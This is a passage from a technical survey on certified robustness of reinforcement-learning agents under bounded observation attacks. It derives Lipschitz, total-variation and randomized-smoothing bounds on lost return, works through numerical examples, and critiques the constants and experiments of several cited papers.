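Refining the bound after step T as well requires knowing how often the attacked agent visits near-ties. Suppose the gaps at the states it visits are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then a gap is small enough for the attack to matter with probability 2L_Qε, and the resulting loss is at most 2L_Qε. The total expected loss is at most (2L_Qε)²/(1 − γ), so halving ε divides the bound by four. With τ = 2, the radius is about 0.023, three times the general radius. But gaps recorded without an attack do not justify this calculation, because an adversary can steer the agent toward near-ties.

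### Continuous actions

When an agent chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as motor torques, a small perturbation usually changes its action slightly. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L_π, the action moves by at most L_π·ε. Its value under Q_π then falls by at most L_Q·L_π·ε, where L_Q is now the constant for Q_π. Adding up these costs with the identity gives

V_π(s₀) − V_π∘ν(s₀) ≤ L_Q·L_π·ε / (1 − γ).

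The factor of 2 disappears because the agent's own action is the reference point, so the proof compares values only at the true state. With L_π = 0.1, L_Q = 16.8 and τ = 2, the certified return radius is about 0.06, about eight times the radius for discrete actions, because this policy's action changes by at most a tenth of the size of each perturbation.

Maran and colleagues prove a more general bound for imitation learning, where one policy copies another. The difference in return is at most L_Q/(1 − γ) times the Kantorovich distance between the two policies' action distributions, averaged over the states that the expert visits, where L_Q is the imitator's. Their proof bounds the difference in both directions, so the undisturbed policy can serve as the imitator and the attacked policy as the expert. The average distance may be much smaller than L_π·ε if the policy is highly sensitive to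 the state in only a few places.

A perturbed observation changes only the action, so the bound needs only the sensitivity of Q_π to actions. With separate constants for states and actions, this sensitivity is L_r^a + γL_p^a·L_V. As before, let L_p^s = 0.9, L_p^a = 0.1 and both reward constants be 1. For L_π = 0.1, L_V is about 8.1 and the sensitivity to actions is about 1.8 instead of 16.8. The return radius for τ = 2 rises from 0.06 to about 0.56. This gain depends on the next state responding weakly to actions, with L_p^a only a ninth of the single constant L_p = 0.9.

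### How far the attacked trajectory drifts

Comparing an attacked episode with an undisturbed one step by step gives the same bound. Let e_t be the average distance between their states at step t. When transitions are random, we pair the possible next states to minimize this average.

The attacked agent sees a state at most ε from its own, so the two actions differ on average by at most L_π(e_t + ε). The next states are therefore at most

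e_{t+1} ≤ L_p(1 + L_π)·e_t + L_p·L_π·ε

apart. The first term carries the existing separation forward, and the second adds the effect of the new perturbation. Write g for the growth factor L_p(1 + L_π). Both episodes start in the same state, so

e_t ≤ L_p·L_π·ε · (1 + g + … + g^(t−1)).

The rewards at step t differ by at most L_r(e_t + L_π(e_t + ε)), which simplifies to

L_r·L_π·ε · (1 + g + … + g^t).

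Discounting and summing these differences gives L_r·L_π·ε/((1 − γ)(1 − γg)). This equals the earlier bound because L_Q = L_r/(1 − γg).

In the running example with L_π = 0.1, g is 0.99 and the separation never exceeds 9ε. The small example with reward s + a, next state 0.9(s + a) and policy a = 0.1s attains the limits on both separation and lost return. If the agent starts at zero and the adversary always reports a state lower by ε, the true state approaches −9ε. The agent loses L_Q·L_π·ε/(1 − γ), or about 34ε, if ε is small enough that the state doesn't reach the cut-off at −1.

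For an episode of T steps without discounting, the loss is at most

L_r·L_π·ε · Σ_{n=1}^{T} (1 + g + … + g^(n−1)).

No condition on g is necessary, but g largely determines how useful the result is. With L_r = 1, the factor that multiplies L_π·ε is:

| Growth factor g | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 41 | 910 |
| 1.0 | 55 | 5,050 |
| 1.1 | 75 | 1,500,000 |

At g = 0.9, the factor grows in proportion to episode length once early errors have died out. At g = 1, it grows with the square of the length, because each perturbation affects all later steps equally. At g = 1.1, it grows exponentially. For L_π = 0.1 and τ = 2, the return radius at g = 1.1 is about 0.27 over 10 steps and 0.000013 over 100.

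### Systems that amplify or correct errors

These growth rates are upper bounds, and errors may grow much more slowly for an agent that corrects them. In the small example with γ = 0.95, the general theorem certifies neither the policy a = 0.2s nor the policy a = −0.2s, because γg exceeds 1 for both.

Suppose both agents start at zero and the adversary may change each observation by 0.001. For the agent with a = 0.2s, the true error grows by 8% per step. After 80 steps the state reaches the end of its range, and the discounted loss is about 1. The agent with a = −0.2s stays within about 0.0006 of zero, and its loss is about 0.013. Computing the sensitivity of Q_π directly gives L_Q = 3.2, and using this value in L_Q·L_π·ε/(1 − γ) certifies the second agent's loss.

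*Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (2021) uses the behaviour of the combined system in a similar way. It proves that a learned policy close enough to the expert keeps the system inside a ball around the origin, so the Lipschitz constant of the combined system has to hold only there. The bound on the loss again has the form of a one-step difference divided by 1 − γ.

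When Q_π is not Lipschitz, no bound of the form constant × ε exists in general. Maran and colleagues construct a Lipschitz MDP and policy for which any proposed constant fails for some second policy with the same L_π. They also prove a weaker bound that uses the Hölder constant H and exponent α of Q_π. For an observation attack it gives

loss ≤ H·(L_π·ε)^α / (1 − γ).

In the running example with L_π = 0.2, an exponent of 0.5 and H = 79, a tolerance of 2 gives a return radius of about 0.000008. The exponent in this kind of bound cannot exceed the critical value ln(1/γ)/ln g.

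### Total variation in place of smooth dynamics

A bound by Zhang and colleagues requires no Lipschitz assumption about the environment. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ) over all states s and all observations ŝ within ε. If every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, action values differ by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ). Changing the action distribution by δ therefore costs at most 2R_maxδ/(1 − γ) in a single step. Summing over all steps gives

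loss ≤ 2R_max·δ / (1 − γ)².

Zhang and colleagues print the constant 2R_max(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²), which is slightly too small because their proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one of its two terms. Suppose, for example, that an agent earns 1 per step while it stays in a state, and −1 per step forever once it leaves. It always stays when it sees this state, but leaves with probability 0.01 when it sees a neighbouring state. With γ = 0.5, an adversary that always shows the neighbour lowers the agent's value from 2 to about 1.921, a loss of about 0.079. This exceeds the bound of 0.06 given by the printed constant, but not the bound of 0.08 given by the corrected one. At γ = 0.99 the two constants differ by only 1%.

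No attack can reduce the return by more than 2R_max/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when δ is below 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only for attacks that change fewer than 1% of the agent's action choices.

For a deterministic policy, δ is 1 as soon as any action changes. The bound then exceeds the largest possible loss by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), however little the change matters. Changing a torque by a millionth of a unit gives the same bound as reversing it, whereas the Lipschitz bound for such a small change is close to zero. Nie and colleagues restate the result with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. This divergence is infinite between two different deterministic actions.

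Randomizing the actions avoids the problem because nearby action distributions then overlap. Maran and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each action. If no action value exceeds Q_max in size, their theorem implies that an attack costs the noisy agent at most

Q_max·L_π·ε / (σ(1 − γ)),

where L_π is the constant of the policy before the noise. With γ = 0.95, rewards between −1 and 1, L_π = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, a tolerance of 2 gives a return radius of 0.025. The theorem compares the noisy agent under attack with the same noisy agent undisturbed, so any return lost to the noise itself is an additional cost. In 2022, Maran and colleagues tested this cost by combining three training algorithms with three simulated control tasks. In at least seven of the nine cases, return did not fall significantly even when the standard deviation of the noise came close to half the width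 of the action range. Adding noise to the observations instead also yields certificates for return, such as the risk-sensitive lower bounds of Li and colleagues.

*Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) combines a Lipschitz policy with total variation for the transitions. The proof compares visitation distributions, which give each state a share of the discounted time that the agent spends there. If the transition probabilities change by at most L_P in total for each unit change in the action, the attacked and undisturbed distributions differ in total variation by at most

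γ·L_P·L_π·ε / (2(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.95, L_P = 1, L_π = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the difference is at most 0.019. If the reward depends only on the state and lies between 0 and 1, the return falls by at most 0.38. This argument requires no limit on the growth factor g, because the total variation distance between two distributions is at most 1 however far apart their states are. But the argument does not apply to deterministic dynamics in which any change of action changes the next state, because L_P is then infinite.

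### Behaviour cloning with a Lipschitz network

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions without using rewards. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, define the certificate of a cloned policy as

Θ(π) = max_s [ V_π(s) − min_ν V_π∘ν(s) ],

the largest loss of expected return from any start state under a per-step limit ε. An upper bound on Θ therefore gives a return radius that holds from every start state. It measures loss relative to the clone's own undisturbed return, so it does not cover the return the clone loses by copying the expert badly.

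For rewards between 0 and R_max, Wu and colleagues prove that Θ(π) ≤ α·L_π·ε. For stochastic policies, α is R_max/(1 − γ)² and L_π measures changes in the action distribution by total variation. For deterministic policies,

α = (L_r + γ·R_max·L_P/(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ),

where L_P limits how fast the transition distributions change in total variation. The proof uses the exchanged form of the identity, with action values under attack. An attacked policy may jump from state to state even if the original policy does not, so the usual formula for L_Q is unavailable. Assuming total variation solves this, because values lie between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ) and their average cannot change faster than the probabilities do. The theorem refers to a local constant at a single state, but the proof requires the largest such constant over all states.

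The limitation is again that L_P is infinite for most deterministic systems. The Hopper, Walker2d, Humanoid and CartPole tasks that Wu and colleagues use in their experiments all simulate deterministic physics, so the theorem gives no finite bound for the deterministic policies they train on the first three. Even with a finite L_P, the bound is weak. If γ = 0.99 and R_max = L_r = L_P = 1, then α = 10,000, and with L_π = 5 the bound exceeds the largest possible loss of 100 once ε passes 0.002.

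The method controls L_π by penalizing the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices when it exceeds a target. The trained network may still exceed the target, so a certificate has to use the trained network's actual product. For deterministic policies, Wu and colleagues also multiply this product by m, the number of action dimensions, to convert it to the Euclidean norm, though √m would be enough.

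They trained each policy on 100 expert episodes and tested it with random noise and two learned attacks. The comparison includes SR²L, a method that trains the policy to act similarly in nearby states chosen by an adversary. The table shows mean returns, and the last three columns give the lowest mean return among the random noise and the two attacks.

| Task and ε | Ordinary clone, no noise | Lipschitz clone, no noise | Ordinary clone, worst noise | SR²L, worst noise | Lipschitz clone, worst noise |
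|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.03 | 3,340 | 3,330 | 889 | 873 | 1,094 |
| Walker2d, 0.03 | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 1,379 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid, 0.03 | 5,399 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 2,430 | 3,548 |
| CartPole, 0.10 | 483 | 473 | 186 | 177 | 207 |

The Lipschitz clones did better under attack on every task and lost little return without one, but the differences on Hopper and CartPole are small, and returns on Walker2d varied with a standard deviation of about 1,600. These returns were measured under particular attacks, and Wu and colleagues do not report Θ for any trained network. The attacks still show that the worst-case loss is large. The Lipschitz clone on Hopper lost about two-thirds of its return under an attack of size 0.03, so its return radius for any smaller loss in total reward is below 0.03.

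### Pruning and the bound on return

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually to make the network smaller. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge et al., 2025) derives a bound on lost return that pruning cannot raise. Like the behaviour-cloning result, the bound limits the worst-case loss of expected return over all start states for a given ε, so it certifies a return radius. It covers only stochastic policies whose action probabilities come from a Gaussian or a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities.

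The proof starts from the bound of Zhang and colleagues and replaces the total variation distance with c·L̃·ε, where L̃ is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant and c converts changes in the network's output into changes in the action distribution. For Gaussian actions with standard deviation σ in every direction, c is 1/(σ√(2π)). For softmax policies the paper uses ¼, which is too small, because c must be at least √2/4, or about 0.35, when two actions are equally likely.

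L̃ is a product with one factor for each layer. Each factor depends only on the absolute sizes of the weights, so pruning a weight (setting it to zero) can lower L̃ but never raise it. Pruning therefore cannot worsen the bound on lost return, but it can increase the return actually lost, despite the paper's title. Suppose a network copies its input x to two units and outputs their difference, which is zero however the input is perturbed. Pruning one of the two output weights makes the output x or −x, which changes with every perturbation. This lowers L̃ from 2 to about 1.41 but raises the true Lipschitz constant from 0 to 1.

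L̃ can also be far above the true Lipschitz constant. A random orthogonal matrix with 256 rows and columns leaves all distances unchanged, yet its factor in L̃ is about 14. Pedley and colleagues use hidden layers of this size, with γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1. At these settings, their bound is below the largest possible loss only if L̃·ε is less than about 0.0025. On Hopper they test ε = 0.075, so L̃ would have to be below about 0.034. They also derive a tighter bound from the network's slope at each state, but pruning can raise that bound.

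Their experiments prune networks during training, when weight updates can increase L̃ again, so the theorem does not predict steady improvement. They trained agents on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah with five random seeds and measured returns under four attacks. For each pruning method, they chose the "sweet spot" with the highest average of normalized clean and attacked returns. On Hopper, removing the 30% of weights with the smallest magnitudes left the clean return unchanged and raised the average return under attack by 26% compared with an unpruned network also trained for robustness. On Walker2d, one variant of this method lowered both returns by 10% at its sweet spot.

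Choosing the best pruning level from the same results used to measure the gain tends to exaggerate it. Pedley and colleagues argue that the gains do not depend on lucky seeds, but their results for the worst seed are mixed. In seven of the twelve combinations of task and pruning method, the worst seed's average return under attack was below the unpruned baseline, and in one case on Walker2d it was 22% of that baseline.

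## Radii obtained by adding noise to observations

So far, a Lipschitz constant has required either smooth rewards and transitions or a specially designed network. Adding noise to observations provides one for any agent whose action values or returns are bounded, even in a discontinuous environment, because averaging over the noise smooths out every jump. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed agent, which acts on noisy observations, and not to the original. The noise usually lowers the agent's reward when there is no attack, and computing the guarantee takes many samples.

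Smoothed agents are of two kinds. An averaging agent evaluates its actions at many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average value. If the averages are exact, its choice is deterministic, so it can have an action radius. A noisy agent adds one random draw to each observation and acts on the result. Its actions vary from run to run, so its certificates concern its return.

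### Averaging action values at one state

CROP, which Wu and colleagues published in 2021, certifies the actions of an averaging agent. Let Q be a network's action values, with all outputs between V_min and V_max, and let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The smoothed action value is

Q̃(s, a) = E[Q(s + η, a)].

Its slope in the direction of a unit vector u is E[Q(s + η, a) · (u·η)]/σ². Because u·η has mean zero, subtracting the midpoint of the range from Q leaves this expression unchanged. The rest of Q is at most W/2 in size, where W = V_max − V_min, and the average size of u·η is σ√(2/π). The slope is therefore at most

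W / (σ√(2π)), or about 0.40·W/σ.

The proof uses only the range of Q, so it requires no condition on γL_p. CROP's published constant is twice as large because it omits the midpoint step. The larger constant is still valid, but it halves any radius computed from it.

Dividing the gap between the two best smoothed values by twice this constant gives a radius, but a larger one is available. The slope can reach its maximum only when the smoothed value is in the middle of the range. Near either end it has to be smaller, and the function Φ⁻¹ from the classifier's smoothing radius accounts for this. If we rescale the smoothed value to lie between 0 and 1, it behaves like the probability of a label, and Φ⁻¹ of it has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. With a₁ and a₂ as the best and second-best actions, the action therefore stays the same for every Euclidean perturbation smaller than

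r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹((Q̃(s, a₁) − V_min)/W) − Φ⁻¹((Q̃(s, a₂) − V_min)/W)].

Suppose the smoothed values of two pushes on a pendulum are 90 and 60, the range is 0 to 100, and σ = 0.1. Then r is about 0.051, while the linear bound gives 0.038, or 0.019 with the published constant. The radius r depends strongly on the range, and falls to 0.020 if we know only that values lie between 0 and 200.

The range of a network's outputs is usually unknown, so CROP estimates it from a large set of valid states and clips the outputs to it. Clipping ensures that the assumption about the range holds, as long as the deployed agent clips its values too. If the estimated range is too narrow, clipping distorts the agent's choices, but the certificate remains valid.

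CROP also has to estimate the averages from samples, so it uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the best action's value from below and the runner-up's from above. With 10,000 noisy copies, a value range of 100 and 95% confidence in each bound, the allowance for sampling error is about 1.2 per action, so CROP can't certify the choice if the gap between the two estimates is below about 2.4. Halving the allowance takes four times as many network evaluations. The agent has to do this sampling at every decision, not just during certification.

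### CROP's bounds on return

CROP offers three methods for its second criterion, a lower bound on return under attack. Two treat the return of a noisy agent as a function of the whole sequence of perturbations. If each of the H perturbations has ℓ2 norm at most ε, the sequence has ℓ2 norm at most ε√H. The first method multiplies ε√H by a Lipschitz constant computed from the range of possible returns, then subtracts the result from the mean return. This lower bound is loose because environments often permit returns far outside the range that the agent actually gets.

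The second method bounds a percentile instead of the mean and needs no range. The p-th percentile of the attacked return is at least the p′-th percentile of the return without an attack, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

For 200 steps, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, the median return under attack is at least the 24th percentile without one.

The third method is the search over attacked paths described earlier, which applies to the averaging agent in a deterministic environment. To find which actions an attack of size ε can cause at a state, CROP replaces the runner-up in the formula for r with the third-best action, the fourth-best and so on. The search then raises ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible, and updates the lowest return found. This lower bound on the return holds however the adversary chooses its perturbations, because the search includes every action they could cause.

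Wu and colleagues applied CROP to nine training methods in two Atari games, a cart-and-pole task and a driving simulator. In Freeway, RadialRL, which trains against a bound on the worst-case loss, had the largest certified radii at every noise level up to σ = 1. More noise barely helped agents with ordinary training. In Pong, the regularizer of Zhang and colleagues did best, but most agents could tolerate noise of only about 0.01 to 0.03. The path search found useful bounds only for small attacks. These bounds often equalled the return under a gradient-based attack, in which case neither the bound nor the attack could be improved at that attack size. The percentile bound was much tighter than the bound on the mean.

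### Why an adaptive adversary breaks the ordinary proof

The ordinary smoothing proof compares two Gaussian distributions with the same shape and different centres. The proof works for CROP's first two methods if the adversary fixes all its perturbations before the episode begins. But an adversary that sees the true state learns something about the earlier noise, because that noise affected the agent's actions and therefore the state. Even the memoryless adversaries in earlier sections choose perturbations that depend on the noise in this way.

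Suppose each observation is a single number, and the adversary raises the second observation by 0.1 if the first noise draw was positive and lowers it by 0.1 otherwise. The joint distribution of the two offsets (noise plus perturbation) is then a Gaussian split in half, with the halves shifted in opposite directions. No single shift of the original Gaussian produces this distribution, so the ordinary proof doesn't apply.

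Kumar and colleagues solved this problem in 2021 with a method called policy smoothing. Their noisy agent faces the adaptive adversary described earlier, whose total Euclidean budget for the episode is B. Let p be the probability, without an attack, that the return reaches some threshold. Under any such attack, the probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

With p = 0.9, σ = 0.2 and B = 0.1, for example, the agent still reaches the threshold with probability at least 0.78.

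Their proof first shows that it is enough to consider deterministic adversaries, because a randomized adversary is a mixture of deterministic ones, and at least one of these does as much harm as the mixture. They then compare every deterministic adversary with a "structured" adversary that uses the entire budget on the first coordinate of the first observation. They use an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about distinguishing two distributions, to show that no adversary can push the probability of success below the lowest value the structured one can achieve across all environments and policies with the same p. This value is easy to compute because the structured adversary only shifts a Gaussian.

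An induction over the steps shows why adapting cannot lower the bound. Write G_b(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − b/σ), and suppose G_b is a valid bound for all steps after the first when the remaining budget is b. If the adversary spends a on the first observation, it has b = √(B² − a²) left. Let p(x) be the chance of success when the first offset is x and no further attack follows. The attacked agent then succeeds with probability at least

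E[G_b(p(η + a))].

This is also the probability of success in a one-step problem with a second noisy coordinate y. Success means y ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p(x)), and a fixed attack shifts x by a and y by b. The attack has length B, so the ordinary smoothing proof applies and gives G_B(p). If the state is random, p varies with it, but G_B is convex in p, so the average of G_B(p) over states is at least G_B of the average p.

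An attack on a particular agent can still do more harm if it adapts. The theorem covers the worst agent with a given p, and for that agent the structured attack is already the most harmful one. Kumar and colleagues construct an example of this worst case, a one-step game in which the agent earns the reward exactly when the first coordinate of its noisy observation is below a cut-off. The bound is therefore the best possible using p and σ alone.

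The theorem also repairs CROP's percentile bound. With B = ε√H, it gives the same formula as before, but the formula now holds against adversaries that react to the state.

### From thresholds to expected return

If returns are never negative, the expected return equals the area under the curve that plots the probability of a return of at least x against x. Kumar and colleagues use their theorem to lower every point on this curve, and the area under the lowered curve is a lower bound on the expected return under an attack with budget B. The largest B for which this bound stays above a chosen value is a certified episode-budget radius for the noisy agent.

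The curve comes from many episodes played with noise but no attack. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the standard allowance for sampling error lowers every probability by about 0.014, so an agent that succeeds in every episode gets p = 0.986 instead of 1. With σ = 0.2, its certified chance of success falls to about 58% at B = 0.4, whereas if p were exactly 1, no attack could lower its chance of success. For outcomes that are simply success or failure, an exact binomial interval gives a better estimate. Acting takes no more computation than before, since the agent evaluates its network once per step.

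Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on the cart-and-pole task, Freeway, a single round of Pong, and Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. In Pong and the cart-and-pole task, the noisy agents' certified return was higher than the return undefended agents achieved under attack. An attack on the noisy agents did far less damage than the certificate allows, but this may be because the attack was weak. For full games of Pong, the certificates did not scale with the length of the game.

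### CAMP: training for a larger radius

Kumar and colleagues add noise during training to prepare an agent for smoothing, but this does not directly enlarge the radius. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (CAMP is short for certified-radius-maximizing policy) adds a term for the radius to the training objective. This is difficult because policy smoothing has no formula for the radius, which has to be found by trying different budgets.

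CAMP first fixes a target ξ for the expected return and solves for the budget. Let r₁ be the lowest return in the sample and p₁ the lower bound on the probability of getting at least r₁. If we keep only the part of the area below r₁, the attacked expected return stays above ξ as long as

B ≤ σ · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(ξ/r₁)].

With σ = 0.2, p₁ = 0.986, a lowest return of 400 and a target of 350, the radius is about 0.21. If even one of the 10,000 episodes has a return of 200, the formula gives no radius for that target. The formula is also unsuitable for training by gradient descent, because r₁ and p₁ come from a sample of whole episodes.

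The second formula, which the paper calls the soft radius, uses the mean return m without an attack. If returns lie between A and A + W, the expected return stays above ξ for

B ≤ σ · [Φ⁻¹((m − A)/W) − Φ⁻¹((ξ − A)/W)].

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 500, σ is 0.2, the noisy agent's mean return is 450 and the target is 350. The soft radius is 0.2 · (Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.7)), or about 0.15. CAMP also gives a linear radius, which uses CROP's published Lipschitz constant and is about 0.05. The table adds the linear radius with the smaller constant derived above. It also adds the policy-smoothing radius for an agent with the same mean, whose return is 500 with probability 0.8 and 250 otherwise. The last column gives each radius divided by √200.

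| Method | Total budget | Limit per step over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, published constant | 0.05 | 0.0035 |
| Linear, smaller constant | 0.10 | 0.0071 |
| Soft radius | 0.15 | 0.011 |
| Policy smoothing, two possible returns | 0.22 | 0.015 |

These figures assume exact means and probabilities. Estimating the mean from 10,000 episodes with 95% confidence reduces the soft radius to about 0.14. More noise does not always increase the radius. If doubling σ to 0.4 lowers the mean return from 450 to 400, the soft radius falls to about 0.13.

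The soft radius cannot exceed the radius from policy smoothing when both use exact probabilities. Because G_B is convex, applying it to each point on the curve and then averaging gives a value at least as large as applying it to the average. The two are equal when every episode earns either the lowest or the highest possible return.

CAMP's proof of the soft radius covers only adversaries that choose their perturbations in advance. It uses the Lipschitz continuity of the expected return as a function of a fixed perturbation sequence Δ, but an adversary that reacts to the state has no fixed Δ. The soft radius still holds for adaptive adversaries, because the theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers them and allows success to be random. If we define an episode with return J as a success with probability (J − A)/W, the overall probability of success is (m − A)/W, and their bound gives exactly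 the soft radius.

### CAMP's training objective

The soft radius depends on whole episodes, so CAMP replaces it with a local radius for each step. The local radius has the same form as CROP's radius, except that each step has its own range of values, and it grows with the gap between the two best action values. Like CROP's radius, it applies to an averaging agent. CAMP instead evaluates a noisy agent, whose action probabilities change under a small perturbation even inside the local radius. The local radius can therefore guide training, but it certifies nothing about the agent that CAMP evaluates.

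Training uses two networks. A reference network learns action values from noisy observations in the usual way. A primary network, which becomes the agent, learns to prefer the same actions and to separate its two best scores. For a noisy observation whose two best scores differ by g, the penalty is

λ · max(0, h − g),

where h is the desired gap and λ sets the weight of the penalty. It applies only where the reference network confirms that the primary network's first choice is better than its second. The desired gap h is the spread between the highest and lowest values in the current batch. CAMP needs a second network because adding the penalty directly to Q-learning inflated the action values and made training unstable.

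The evaluation used the policy-smoothing certificate with 10,000 episodes, so its results do not depend on the soft or local radius. The baselines were agents with ordinary noisy training and agents with noise in their network weights. In a cart-and-pole task where the agent sees the last five observations, CAMP doubled the certified return at σ = 0.4 for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. It also outperformed the baselines at every noise level in a driving simulator. Gains were smaller in the Atari games, and in Freeway they were clearest for total budgets between 38 and 102, measured in grey levels. Changing every pixel of one 84 × 84 frame by a single grey level uses a budget of 84.

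Training took about twice as long in most tasks. In Freeway, for example, it took 30 GPU-hours instead of 15. When the researchers trained agents without noise, CAMP's returns were close to those of ordinary training. The largest difference was in the five-observation task, where CAMP scored 195.8 and ordinary training scored 199.5.

The paper attributes the improvement to wider gaps and reports the smallest gap over 10,000 cart-and-pole games, which was 0 for both baselines and at most 0.0002 for CAMP. A gap this small gives almost no protection in the worst state, as expected from the connectedness argument for action radii. The gains in certified return more likely come from wider gaps at typical states, but the paper does not report those gaps.

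### Certificates from distances between distributions

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, bound the expected return of a noisy agent directly, without going through thresholds. Let P be the distribution of episodes without an attack and P′ the distribution under attack. An f-divergence measures how far apart they are by

D_f(P′‖P) = E_P[f(z)],

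where z is the ratio of an episode's probability under attack to its probability without one, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Total variation distance is the special case f(z) = |z − 1|/2. If no attack within the budget can raise the divergence above some limit D, the worst-case expected return is at least

u · (c − D − E_P[f\*(c − J/u)])

for every u > 0 and every number c. Here J is the return of an episode, and f\*(y) is the largest value of xy − f(x) over all x > 0. The proof takes the inequality xy ≤ f(x) + f\*(y), with x = z and y = c − J/u, and averages both sides.

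Every choice of u and c gives a valid bound, but a poor choice gives a weaker one. Mu and colleagues find good values from 1,000 episodes, then use 10,000 new episodes to compute a bound that holds with 99% confidence. In the cart-and-pole task, this took 0.016 seconds per budget, compared with 0.039 for policy smoothing. In Freeway, both methods took 0.03 seconds.

They report tighter bounds than policy smoothing, especially in Freeway at large budgets, and argue that their bounds are never weaker. However, these bounds cannot be tighter when the probabilities are known exactly. An example is an environment where the return depends only on the first coordinate of the first noisy observation and falls as that coordinate rises. For every threshold, shifting that coordinate by B lowers the probability that the return reaches the threshold to exactly the value policy smoothing gives. Any valid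 bound that uses only the distribution of returns must also hold in this environment, so it cannot exceed that value. A measured advantage must therefore come from the treatment of sampling error or from a mistake.

The treatment of rare episodes is one possible cause. For the divergence that Mu and colleagues use with Euclidean budgets, f\*(y) is infinite when y exceeds 1, so u and c have to satisfy c − J/u ≤ 1 for the lowest return that can occur, not just the lowest in a sample, because an attack may make a very rare failure common. In Freeway, the largest budget is 0.4 and the smaller noise level is 0.03, so an attack can shift the Gaussian by about 13 standard deviations. The original and shifted Gaussians then have almost no overlap, and a valid certificate can guarantee little more than the lowest return the noisy agent could get.

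Mu and colleagues also use total variation distance to certify against attacks with a limited 1-norm, the sum of all absolute changes. Their formula for this distance, 2Φ(B/(2σ²) − 1), is wrong, since it gives 0.32 when there is no attack. The correct value is 2Φ(B/(2σ)) − 1. Even with this correction, the method adds nothing to policy smoothing. A perturbation's 1-norm is never smaller than its Euclidean norm, so a Euclidean certificate for B covers every attack with 1-norm up to B, and it can be much stronger. If each episode returns 0 or 500 with a mean of 450, σ = 0.2 and B = 0.1, the total variation method bounds the loss at 99 and policy smoothing bounds it at 59.

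Mu and colleagues' third certificate addresses an attack that changes the agent's actions but not its observations. The budget is the number of changed actions, and the smoothed agent deliberately takes an action other than its first choice with a fixed probability. In the cart-and-pole task, they tested probabilities of 0.16 and 0.3 with budgets of up to ten changed actions, and the higher probability made the agent more robust.

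### A certificate for risk-averse objectives

Li and colleagues extend this method to the risk-sensitive value introduced earlier, (1/β)·log E[exp(β · return)] with β < 0. They replace the return J in the optimization with −exp(βJ), then convert the result back. The certificate again applies to the noisy agent.

For example, if an episode returns 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and β = −0.6, then without an attack the mean is 0.9 and the risk-sensitive value is 0.87. For B = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, policy smoothing guarantees a success probability, and hence a mean, of at least 0.78, which implies a risk-sensitive value of at least 0.73.

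To compute the divergence, Li and colleagues assume that the adversary perturbs only the first state. They argue that an early perturbation affects everything afterwards, but this does not rule out later perturbations being worse. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues does justify the assumption. It bounds how much any adaptive attack can raise or lower the probability of any event, and the two divergences Li and colleagues use, for the 1-norm and the Euclidean norm, depend only on such changes. Shifting the first observation by B therefore maximizes both divergences.

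To find which training produces the best certificates, Li and colleagues train agents with different values of β and certify each one for both the mean return and several levels of risk aversion. The tasks are a simulated lunar landing with σ = 0.05, the cart-and-pole task with σ = 0.2, and a machine-maintenance problem with σ = 0.5. Agents trained to be risk-averse generally had higher certified bounds than agents trained for the mean, even when the certificate was for the mean. In the lunar landing task, the bounds rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. Li and colleagues describe this as the first attempt to improve such certificates through training, although CAMP had done so in 2025.

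They report the largest advantage at large budgets, where the evidence is weakest. In the lunar landing task, budgets go up to 1, which is 20 times the noise level, so the bounds at the largest budgets depend almost entirely on the assumed lowest possible return.

The maintenance problem suggests why moderate risk aversion helps. A machine wears out at random over ten levels, and repairing it costs 2 before it fails and 5 afterwards. The best policy repairs it once wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. A badly worn machine is then further above the threshold, so an attack has to distort the reading more to prevent a necessary repair. With too much risk aversion, the agent repairs machines that are still in good condition, and the cost of the extra repairs outweighs the gain in robustness.

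## Where the constants come from and when the assumptions fail

Adding noise to observations makes it possible to certify an agent without knowing how smooth its environment is. Most other certificates divide by a Lipschitz constant, and they hold only if the value used is at least as large as the true constant.

Measurements alone cannot establish an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L. The ratio of output change to input change is at most L for any two inputs, so the steepest pair in a sample gives only a lower bound. Searching for steep points with an optimizer has the same limitation, because the search may miss a steeper region. Slopes measured on a grid do give an upper bound if the slope itself changes at a rate of at most M, because the slope within a distance h of a grid point can then exceed the measured one by at most Mh. This still requires proving or assuming a value for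 M.

Underestimating a constant can make the certified radius much too large. The running example's L_Q of 6.9 assumes L_p = 0.9. If the true L_p is 1.0, then L_Q is 20, and every radius computed from 6.9 is almost three times too large.

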